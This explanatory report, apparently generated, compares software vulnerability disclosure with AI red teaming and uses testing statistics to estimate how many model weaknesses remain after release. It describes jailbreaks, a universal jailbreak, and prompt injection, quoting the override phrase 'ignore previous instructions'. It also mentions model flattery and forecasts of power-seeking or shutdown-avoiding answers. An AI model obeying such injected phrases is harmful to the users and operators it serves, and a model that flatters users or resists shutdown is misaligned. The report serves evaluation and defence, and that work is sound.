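# What software vulnerability data implies about the limits of AI red teaming before release

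## How software flaws and model weaknesses are found, disclosed and fixed

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to break its security. Vendors test their products before release, and outside researchers keep testing them for as long as people use them. Since 1999, a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has given known vulnerabilities their own numbers. It held 418,263 records on 3 November 2026, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). AI developers use a newer practice called red teaming, in which people try to make a model fail, as an adversary would, before it is released. A tester may find a jailbreak, which is an input that gets past the model's safeguards, or may notice that the model flatters its users. Both are examples of what this report calls a model weakness, which is a reproducible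 way in which a model or its safeguards fail to behave as the developer intends, with or without an attacker.

Programs that engineers have tested for years still turn out to have serious flaws after release, which raises the question of how much a few weeks of red teaming can show about a model. Software security has decades of relevant records, with dates. How well they apply to models depends on how similar software flaws and model weaknesses are, from how they arise to how people fix them.

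### The life of a software vulnerability

A software flaw begins when a programmer writes a faulty line of code or chooses a weak design. Hardly anyone can later say when this happened. Vendors list the affected versions, but Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that these lists contain version numbers, not dates.

A flaw may be discovered within weeks or only after decades. Some people find flaws by reading the code, while others run a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large amounts of malformed input until something breaks. No method is guaranteed to find every flaw. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that whether a program is free of exploitable states is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every program.

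The finder then reports the flaw to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against the others in the queue, and then prepares a patch. A finder usually describes one way of reaching the faulty code, and CERT/CC advises developers to search for others before they settle on a repair. Developers who skip this step may block the reported attack but leave its cause in place.

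Disclosure usually comes with the patch or just after it. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports that the fix preceded the disclosure in 86% of the cases in its data and followed it in 6%. In one of its examples, the Apache James project released a corrected version of its mail server on 19 October 2017 and announced the security release that evening. A patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it, which the vendor mostly cannot control.

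Attacks can begin at any point in this sequence. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library used by many Java programs, had been in the code since 2013 when an Alibaba engineer reported it to the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021. The earliest known attack took place on 1 December, a week after the report and eight days before the flaw became public. Apache had released a corrected version by 10 December, as mass attacks began, but had to release another within days because the first did not fully fix the flaw. Attackers continued to exploit it long afterwards on machines whose owners had installed neither version.

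Few vulnerabilities have such a full chronology. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of attack. They found a dated patch for fewer than one in six, and no public record for any of them of the day the vendor learned of the problem. They could determine whether evidence of attack or evidence of a patch came first in 366 cases, and in 59 of those the evidence of attack came first. The true share may be higher, because most of their attack dates are the days a catalogue listed the flaw, and attacks start earlier than that. But their patch dates can also be late, which would have the opposite effect.

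### Red teaming before a model's release

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel of 1812, a war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy. By the 1980s, the US National Security Agency had teams probing classified computer systems in the same spirit. The paper's working definition of AI red teaming is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation.

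The developer's own staff do much of the testing, and they can test unfinished versions. Developers also hire contractors, including specialists in subjects such as chemistry or virology, where an engineer cannot tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds confident. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute get early access to some models. The time available for testing runs from the end of training to the launch. OpenAI spent about six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023 and brought in more than fifty outside experts. Some later models have been tested for only weeks or days.

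A red-teaming campaign produces prompts and transcripts, sorted by type of harm, often with a success rate for each type of attack. The developer retrains the model on the worst of them, or adjusts its classifiers (separate models that block requests or answers they classify as harmful), and tests again. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the UK institute reported a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in the spring of 2026. It produced forbidden material about cyberattacks on every query the testers tried.

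The value of a clean result depends on what the testers attempted, and testing practice is uneven. Majumdar and colleagues complain that the field has no agreed scope or standard of assessment, that most testing is in English, and that testers concentrate on the model while neglecting the product around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about red teams in computer security. The AI teams did not report a planning stage, in which a security team and its client agree on aims, limits and the adversary to imitate. The security teams did plan, but none of them had attacked an AI component. If no adversary is named, a developer knows that the testers failed to break the model but not which other attackers would also fail.

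### The two lifecycles side by side

AI lags behind software most visibly in reporting. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 vendors had no channel for reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. AI and software also differ at the other stages, though not always to AI's disadvantage.

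| Stage | Software vulnerability | Model weakness | What the difference does to the value of tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A programmer writes faulty code or picks a weak design | Training on data produces behaviour that nobody wrote | Lowers it: testers have no source code to read for the cause |
| Discovery | Reading code, fuzzing, noticing an attack | Trying inputs and reading the answers | Lowers it: after release every user is a potential finder |
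| Report | To the vendor or a coordinator | To the developer, if it has a channel | Lowers it: what testers miss may take longer to reach the developer |
| Disclosure | An advisory and a CVE number, usually with a fix | A paper, a system card or a social media post, seldom a CVE number | Unclear: thin records hide how much the tests missed |
| Patch | A code change that removes the cause | Retraining or a new classifier, often a partial remedy | Lowers it: finding a weakness does not ensure its removal |
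| Uptake | Each owner installs the fix, or does not | The developer updates a hosted model for everyone; copies of an open-weight model stay as they are | Makes misses cheaper in a hosted model, dearer in an open-weight one |
| Attack | At any point after introduction | At any point after someone gains access | Little difference |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot update the copies. Developers can repair a hosted model quickly, but Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users cannot see which version they have, and that nobody outside can reproduce a problem once the developer has changed the model. With a software vulnerability, anyone can still examine the old version. The small number of documented weaknesses in hosted models is therefore poor evidence that testers caught most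 of them.

### What counts as one weakness

Asking whether testing finds most of a model's weaknesses assumes that they can be counted. The CVE Program counts software vulnerabilities by the fixes they need. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisations that assign CVE numbers should give two flaws separate numbers if they can be fixed independently, and a single number if in doubt. The program's older *CVE Counting Rules* state the test more concretely, as whether a programmer could write a code fix for only the bug in question. Applying the test takes judgement, as the current rules note, but it generally works because a bug is in particular lines of code. Ten routes of attack that lead to the same faulty line therefore count as one vulnerability.

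*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares two attacks that look alike. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field such as a search box, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can permanently prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command so that the database never treats it as an instruction. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in text that a model will read, such as a CV containing the words "ignore previous instructions". The model has no separate place for instructions, because it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. A filter can block that phrase, but an attacker can reword it in endless ways.

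Model weaknesses can also depend on chance, as the same prompt may get a refusal on one attempt and a forbidden answer on the next. Suppose a prompt succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, with each attempt independent of the others. A tester who tries it ten times has a chance of 1 − (199/200)¹⁰, or about 5%, of seeing it work at least once, while a million attempts by the public would produce about 5,000 successes. A software tester can usually confirm a flaw by running the code again, but a model tester has to estimate how often the prompt succeeds. Somebody then has to decide what rate is too high.

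Suppose testers have a thousand paraphrases of one jailbreak. They have found a thousand weaknesses if they count prompts, but only one if they count techniques. If they count repairs, as the CVE Program does, the number depends on the repair. A round of retraining might stop all thousand paraphrases, or it might stop 600 and make some unrelated request easier to abuse. Counting prompts makes testing look more complete than it is. A classifier that blocks 990 of the thousand has removed 99% of the weaknesses if testers count prompts but none if they count techniques, because an attacker needs only one phrasing that works.

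The same problem arises between companies. Sinha and colleagues report that researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Under the CVE rules, products share a number only if they share the faulty code. Two models from rival companies share no such code, yet the same method of attack works on both.

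Sinha and colleagues suggest borrowing another software catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists types of mistake, whereas the CVE catalogue lists individual instances. An AI weakness without a known fix would be a type, and each attack that exploits it would be an instance. The weakness catalogue already has an entry for prompt injection. Under that entry, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists a vulnerability in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, and gives the exact versions affected. The vulnerability let an attacker extract the contents of private discussions. GitLab could repair its product, but the type of weakness remains, for GitLab and for everyone else. A tester who has listed a hundred instances of it still does not know how many are left.

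### Three test cases

Which failures get recorded depends on how a vulnerability or flaw is defined. The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A looser clause also covers conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. Cattell and colleagues propose a wider term, flaw, for any "unexpected model behavior" that falls outside the purpose and limits the developer has set for the model. Longpre and colleagues define flaws more broadly still, as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

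A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to give instructions for a chemical weapon involves no break-in, data leak or server outage. The CVE rules also say that getting round an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, and refusal training and classifiers fit that description well. Someone who wants the jailbreak counted could still appeal to the clause on security policy, and the rules forbid rejecting a case solely because the technology is AI. Cattell and colleagues would decide by the model card, the document in which a developer states what a model is for and where its limits are. They would count the jailbreak as a flaw if the developer promises there that the chatbot will refuse such requests, but not if the card describes a model without protections. Google draws a comparable line in its reward programme for outside finders. According to Longpre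 and colleagues, it defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere.

Flattery is harder to classify. If a user shows the model a poor business plan and the model calls it excellent, that is not a vulnerability, because there is no attacker and no breach. Whether it is a flaw in Cattell and colleagues' sense depends on how often it happens, because they assume that everyone expects models to make mistakes. They treat one spam message that gets past a filter as an ordinary error, but consider an easy method for evading the filter worth reporting. Somebody would therefore have to show, on a fair sample of prompts, that the model flatters users more often than the limit in its model card, which is impossible if the card sets no limit. Longpre and colleagues' definition easily covers this case, but it also covers almost any complaint about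 a model.

The third case, CVE-2025-54795, is clearly a software vulnerability. It is a command-injection bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that let an attacker run commands of their choosing through the tool. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* lists it as fixed in version 1.0.20. The word "flaw" fits it badly, because Cattell and colleagues define a flaw in terms of model behaviour and this bug is in the software around the model, although their reporting form does cover infrastructure.

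According to the CVE Board's minutes (2025), its AI working group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. That may be true only of the issues that reach the group. The CVE definition of a vulnerability leaves out most jailbreaks and all flattery, so the catalogue will contain few model weaknesses however many exist, and developers cannot use its totals to estimate how many to expect.

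### A branch of computer security, or a separate field

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cybersecurity red teaming and should rejoin it. Most AI products consist of a model wrapped in layers of ordinary software, and attackers will target whichever part is easiest to break. Security teams already have agreed rules of engagement and disclosure practices that AI teams would otherwise have to invent. Sinha and colleagues respond to the objection that model weaknesses often have no fix by arguing that the same is true of some software and hardware flaws. Examples include Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. In such cases, defenders patch known attacks and make others harder to carry out.

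Those who want a separate category fear that the security framework will impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing, and some of them want separate centres for handling AI reports. Much of the evidence for treating AI weaknesses and software flaws differently comes from CSET's study of how disclosure must adapt to machine learning. Patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of the problem and can make the system perform worse. A system that adapts to each user may have weaknesses that no other copy shares. CSET also judged attacks on machine-learning systems to be brittle and of little practical use outside the laboratory. That judgment is hard to defend for language models now that testers have a jailbreak that worked on every query they tried.

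In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) want AI to have a disclosure system like the one computer security built, and say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Both claims can be true if "fix" means stopping the reported technique, which a company can often do, rather than eliminating the type of weakness behind it.

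Much of the disagreement is about what is being tested. For a finished product, with its logins, plug-ins and stored data, Sinha and colleagues have the better argument, and a red team that ignores the ordinary software will miss the easiest way in. For the narrower question of how many weaknesses remain in a model when testing stops, the case for treating model weaknesses as a separate category is stronger, because model failures are measured as rates and nobody has agreed on what counts as one weakness. Software records are therefore a fair guide to how finders, attackers and vendors behave, but a much weaker guide to how many weaknesses remain. Estimates based on them are probably also too optimistic, because a software tester can read the code and check that a repair has removed the cause of a flaw, while a red teamer can seldom be sure what the cause is or whether a repair has removed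 it.

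## Theory: how many flaws remain after testing

Testers can estimate how often a model's remaining weaknesses will cause failures, even if they cannot list those weaknesses. Ecologists faced a similar problem with species they had not yet seen, and software engineers borrowed their methods to decide when to stop testing. The methods work well when testing resembles later use. Red teaming often does not, which can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on how the testing differs from later use.

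### Common flaws come first

Suppose each prompt is drawn independently from the same pool and has probability p of exposing a particular weakness. The weakness stays hidden after one prompt with probability 1 − p, and after n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers therefore see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a weakness appears once in a million prompts, a team that tries 100,000 prompts has about a 9.5% chance of finding it. If the public then sends the model a billion prompts a day, the weakness will appear about 1,000 times on the first day. Tripling the number of test prompts raises the team's chance to only 26%, and reaching 95% would take about three million.

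A model has many weaknesses, each with its own probability p of being found in a single trial. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) gives the expected number found in n trials as the sum of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all of them. The expected number of new finds on the next trial is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ. Every term gets smaller as n grows, and the terms for common weaknesses shrink fastest because testers have probably found those already. The weaknesses that remain each have little chance of turning up, so on average each new find takes more trials than the last.

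### What a clean result rules out

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

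| Test prompts, all without failure | Chance that they would have exposed a one-in-a-million weakness | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound, with a billion prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | Almost 100% | 1 in a billion | 1 |

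These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. But a developer who wants evidence from plain sampling that a model fails less than once a day would have to test it on about three days' worth of public use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

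### Learning from what appeared only once

Testers can estimate how much they have missed from how often each known weakness appears in their log. They can use the Good-Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through the story of the Enigma machine. The estimator puts the chance that the next trial shows a new weakness at f₁/n, where n is the number of trials so far and f₁ is the number of weaknesses seen exactly once. This is the share of trials in the log that showed a weakness no other trial did. Each of those trials would have shown something new if it had come last.

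Suppose 10,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use exposed 40 weaknesses: 20 of them once, 10 twice, 6 three times and 4 four times. The chance that the next prompt exposes a new weakness is then about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. Of a million prompts from users, about 2,000 would expose weaknesses that testers had not seen. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) explains a related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimator, which predicts how many new weaknesses further sampling will reveal. For a second sample of the same size, the formula alternately adds and subtracts the counts, so another 10,000 prompts should reveal about 20 − 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 new weaknesses.

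*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the Good-Turing estimate to developers deciding whether to release a program, and describes it as a conservative bound. The estimate is conservative on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters by users, it averaged 8.1%, while the true probability averaged 7.7%. But it was at or above the true probability in only 57% of the simulated samples, so a developer, who has just one sample, could easily underestimate the risk.

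The estimator also fails when testers have found nothing, because f₁ is then zero and so is the estimate. Researchers who study fuzzing avoid this problem by counting something more common than bugs. In Marcel Böhme's framework, *STADS* (2018), each path that an input takes through the program can count as a species. The chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes a new vulnerability. In one campaign, the estimated chance of a new path was 7 in a million after twelve hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. A language model runs much the same computation on every prompt, so red teamers have no obvious counterpart to a new path and have to use the rule of three when they find no flaws.

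### Why reliability grows slowly

A single flaw that makes a share r of tests fail has a chance of about e⁻ʳᵗ of surviving t tests, which falls quickly as t grows. The failure rate of a large system falls much more slowly. In the mid-1980s, an engineer named Adams studied the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the failure rate fell only in proportion to 1/t. Similarly, engineers of safety-critical systems use the rule of thumb that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run 10,000 hours between failures.

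*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains how a system can improve slowly even though each of its flaws vanishes quickly. After t tests, testers have almost certainly found and fixed the flaws whose probability of causing a failure in a single test, r, is well above 1/t. Flaws with r well below 1/t are still there but rarely cause a failure. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from flaws with r near 1/t, and as testing continues, they come from rarer and rarer flaws.

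A flaw that causes failures at rate r contributes re⁻ʳᵗ to the expected failure rate after t tests. This contribution peaks at about 0.37/t, when r = 1/t, so a hundred flaws can contribute at most about 37/t, whatever their rates. For the total failure rate to stay near a 1/t curve, the system must have flaws at every level of rarity. Brady and colleagues show that the required density of flaws is k/r, where k is a constant for the system. The total failure rate is then the integral of r × (k/r) × e⁻ʳᵗ over all r, which equals k/t. This density puts the same number of flaws, about 2.3k, into every tenfold band of rarity.

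Suppose k is 10 and the flaws range from ones that appear in one test in ten to ones that appear in one in a trillion. The system starts with about 253 flaws and fails roughly once per test. After 100,000 tests, it fails about once in 10,000, so testing has removed 99.99% of the failures but only about 98 of the flaws, or 39%. Ten times as much testing would cut the failure rate by another factor of ten and find about 23 more flaws. Whether testing has found most of the problem therefore depends on whether one counts flaws or the failures they cause. The 39% also depends on the assumed limit of one in a trillion, which no practical amount of testing could check.

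The upper limit on what each flaw contributes follows from simple calculus. The claim that real systems stay close to a 1/t curve rests on a more general argument about large systems and on Adams's data, in which the spread of flaws was close to 1/r among the rarer ones and steeper among the common ones. A small program can improve faster than a 1/t curve predicts. In the *STADS* example, doubling the time cut the chance of a new path almost ninefold, whereas a 1/t curve would have halved it. The theory doesn't settle whether mature software ever runs out of flaws, so that question has to be checked against historical records.

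A language model's failure rate could also fall more slowly than 1/t. Brady and colleagues assume that testers run more tests than there are flaws, which is a safe assumption for software because the number of lines of code limits the number of bugs. Nobody has established a similar limit for language models. If a model has more separate weaknesses than testers have prompts, and each is about equally rare, fixing the ones they find will hardly change the failure rate.

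### What more effort buys each side

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson applied the 1/t result to an old dispute about whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose that keeping the code secret makes every flaw seven times harder to find. Attackers will work more slowly, but the testers before them will have done so too, leaving more of the easy flaws in place. These effects cancel out, so attackers need about as long to find a flaw as they would with open code. By the same reasoning, a tool that speeds up everyone's search for jailbreaks by the same factor favours neither side in the long run, provided that developers use it from the start and fix what they find.

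Attackers have the advantage when a system has a very large number of rare flaws. Anderson imagines a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one and can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and so has roughly a 0.1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses.

That calculation assumes that each repair removes one bug. If the bugs came in families of 1,000, and fixing one bug fixed its whole family, the defender's million hours of testing would give a 63% chance of having fixed the bug the attacker found. A model may be easier to defend than Anderson's imaginary program when one round of retraining stops a whole family of jailbreaks.

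Böhme and Falk directly measured how much computing power it takes to find new flaws. They ran two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for more than four years of processor time in total. They simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times, so a discovery after six hours on one machine counted as a discovery after three hours on two. On one set of 25 programs, 512 simulated machines needed less than a minute to find the same flaws that one machine had found in five hours and forty minutes. But each additional new flaw required the number of machines to grow by a constant factor, and for some programs even that was not enough. This matches the theory of Brady and colleagues, in which the number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of t. The simulation ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so its results are a lower bound on the computing power needed.

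The same law can reassure a defender who has already searched hard. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses a hundred times as many and finds five critical bugs, which it fixes. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines for a month to find five more. However, this holds only if the attacker searches in the same way. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the residual-risk estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency. An attacker with a new method may find bugs in a day that the old method would miss even on a million machines.

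### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The estimates so far use only whether each trial failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measure how close each trial came to failing. A prompt that gets a refusal may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a forbidden answer on another attempt. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can calculate it for a specific answer without waiting for the model to give that answer, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

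Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. If the tail of the scores has a shape known as Gumbel, the points lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

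In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst prompt's elicitation probability by the same proportion. If the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then about one in 32,000 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about one in 2,400 for the worst in 100,000, even if none of the first 1,000 prompts produced a bad answer.

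To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the case they highlight, which used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

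However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude when Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

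Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion prompts a day means forecasting across six. They also drew the test prompts and the simulated deployment from the same pool, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the forecasts would hold up when attackers change tactics.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real chatbot prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

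Schwarzer and Niekum trace the worst errors to rare kinds of prompt. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were ordinary attempts to extract it, but 0.32% ended in strings of text that an algorithm had optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary attempts cannot predict the results of the optimised ones, however many ordinary attempts are added. They argue that no forecaster can succeed if the common prompts reveal little about the rare ones. They propose training the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, both of which used small models and artificial tasks.

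*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of rare failures by sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe model. To correct for using that model, it weights each answer by how likely the real model would be to give it. This method can estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of containing even one failure. But it estimates the risk for a given prompt, and testers still have to think of the prompt.

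Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also search across prompts. In each round, their procedure keeps the most extreme fraction of the results and generates similar prompts for the next round. It then multiplies the fractions together to estimate the probability of the final results. If each round kept a tenth, six rounds would reach events with a probability of one in a million. They used the procedure to make models produce excessively long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates for real users.

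### When the trials are not random

The random-trial formula overstates how many flaws a red team will miss among the kinds of attack it knows well, because red teamers choose their prompts rather than drawing them at random. An expert who suspects that a model will reveal a dangerous recipe inside a short story may confirm it in an afternoon, even if ordinary users would trigger that flaw only once in a million prompts.

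The same skill at finding flaws makes it hard to estimate how many are left. Eshra and colleagues point out that automated red teaming finds severe failures by moving towards prompts that work, so it doesn't measure how common those failures are. A success rate of 5% among hand-picked attacks does not mean that 5% of users will see a failure. Similarly, a run of 3,000 failed attacks supports an upper limit of one in 1,000 only for the success rate of further attacks of the same sort.

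Search that learns from earlier attempts introduces another error. At ESEC/FSE (2021), a software engineering conference, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz presented work on fuzzers that save promising inputs and build on them. The chance that such a fuzzer finds a particular bug rises over time because the saved inputs bring it closer to the bug. Estimators that assume a fixed chance therefore underestimate the residual risk. Human red teamers also build on near misses, so a week without new findings near the end of a campaign is weaker evidence of low residual risk than the formulas imply.

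Differences between testers and users usually have an effect in the same direction. Brady and colleagues observe that a team can test a program until it seems reliable, only for a second tester to quickly find important bugs. The first team's failure rate applied only to the parts of the program that team had exercised. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same point about Good-Turing estimates. An estimate based on a fuzzer's results describes what that fuzzer would find next, so estimating what users would find requires a sample of users.

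Even a small gap in coverage can matter at scale. Suppose that 1% of users write in languages the red team never tried, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of their prompts. The overall failure rate is only one in 100,000, but a billion prompts a day would produce 10,000 failures, and no number of further tests in English would reveal them. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two pools of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, once the deployment is large enough.

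Attackers widen the gap because they repeat whatever works. A jailbreak that one user in a million would stumble on becomes common once someone posts it online. Average failure rates are therefore a reasonable guide to accidental failures, such as flattery or bad advice, but a poor guide to misuse. For the worst kinds of misuse, the time it takes the first capable attacker to get past the safeguards is more relevant.

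Overlap between weaknesses can make the estimate too high or too low. Good-Turing overstates the risk when many items appear together for a single reason. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a fuzzer that enters a new part of a program on its hundredth run. The number of code blocks seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability of seeing something new becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme correct this by counting the runs that contain a block seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100. In tests on eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the older estimate's, and testers who relied on the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping.

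A red team's estimate also depends on whether it counts prompts or techniques. Suppose a team logs 10,000 prompts, and a single technique succeeds in 500 different wordings. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next prompt reveals something new is 5% if the team counts wordings and zero if it counts techniques. A Good-Turing figure for a model therefore means little unless the developer also states what was counted.

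Overlap among failed attempts makes a model look safer than it is. If 100,000 failed attempts are 1,000 rewordings of each of 100 ideas, and rewordings of the same idea nearly always succeed or fail together, the team has run only about 100 independent trials. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of such ideas that would work, instead of 0.003%.

A developer can avoid some of these errors by keeping two kinds of test apart. Red teamers can search wherever they expect problems, while the developer estimates the failure rate from a separate random sample of realistic conversations. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" resembles the second kind. Eshra and colleagues describe it as a way to estimate how often a behaviour would occur under prompts like those of real users. Its estimates, too, become less precise as events become rarer. A million simulated prompts without a failure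 would still be compatible with 3,000 failures a day in a model that receives a billion prompts daily. The simulated prompts would also leave out any method of attack that users have yet to invent.

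## Observation: how long software flaws stay hidden and how soon they are attacked

The theory of testing predicts that new flaws will turn up more and more slowly, but it does not give the rate for a real program or establish whether the supply ever runs low. Researchers have tried to find out by working out when each known flaw entered the code and when somebody reported it. They disagree about how fast the supply shrinks, if it shrinks at all, but agree that a typical flaw usually stays hidden for a year or more, and often for several.

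### Whether searching uses up the supply

If finding and fixing flaws makes a program safer, people should find fewer new ones in the same version as it ages. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for that decline in the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. ICAT did not record when a flaw entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest affected version. After he discarded the entries he could not date, 1,391 flaws in widely used programs remained.

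He followed single versions of four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), with between 39 and 111 flaws each, and fitted curves to the rate at which flaws were found. None of the four had a significant decline. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, and from 1997 to 2000 only the 1999 group had a clear decline. The rate did fall when he pooled all the flaws, but pooling exaggerates the decline because a program released in 2000 could not yet have contained a five-year-old flaw. Even on the pooled curve, people needed about 2.5 years to find half the flaws. Severe flaws disappeared no faster than the rest.

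In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered him with a study of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and traced each through the project's version history to the release that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in version 2.3, where the study began. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Under the best-fitting statistical model, the rate of new reports fell from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 a day at the end, which is still about nine a year. The model also implied that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in the original version.

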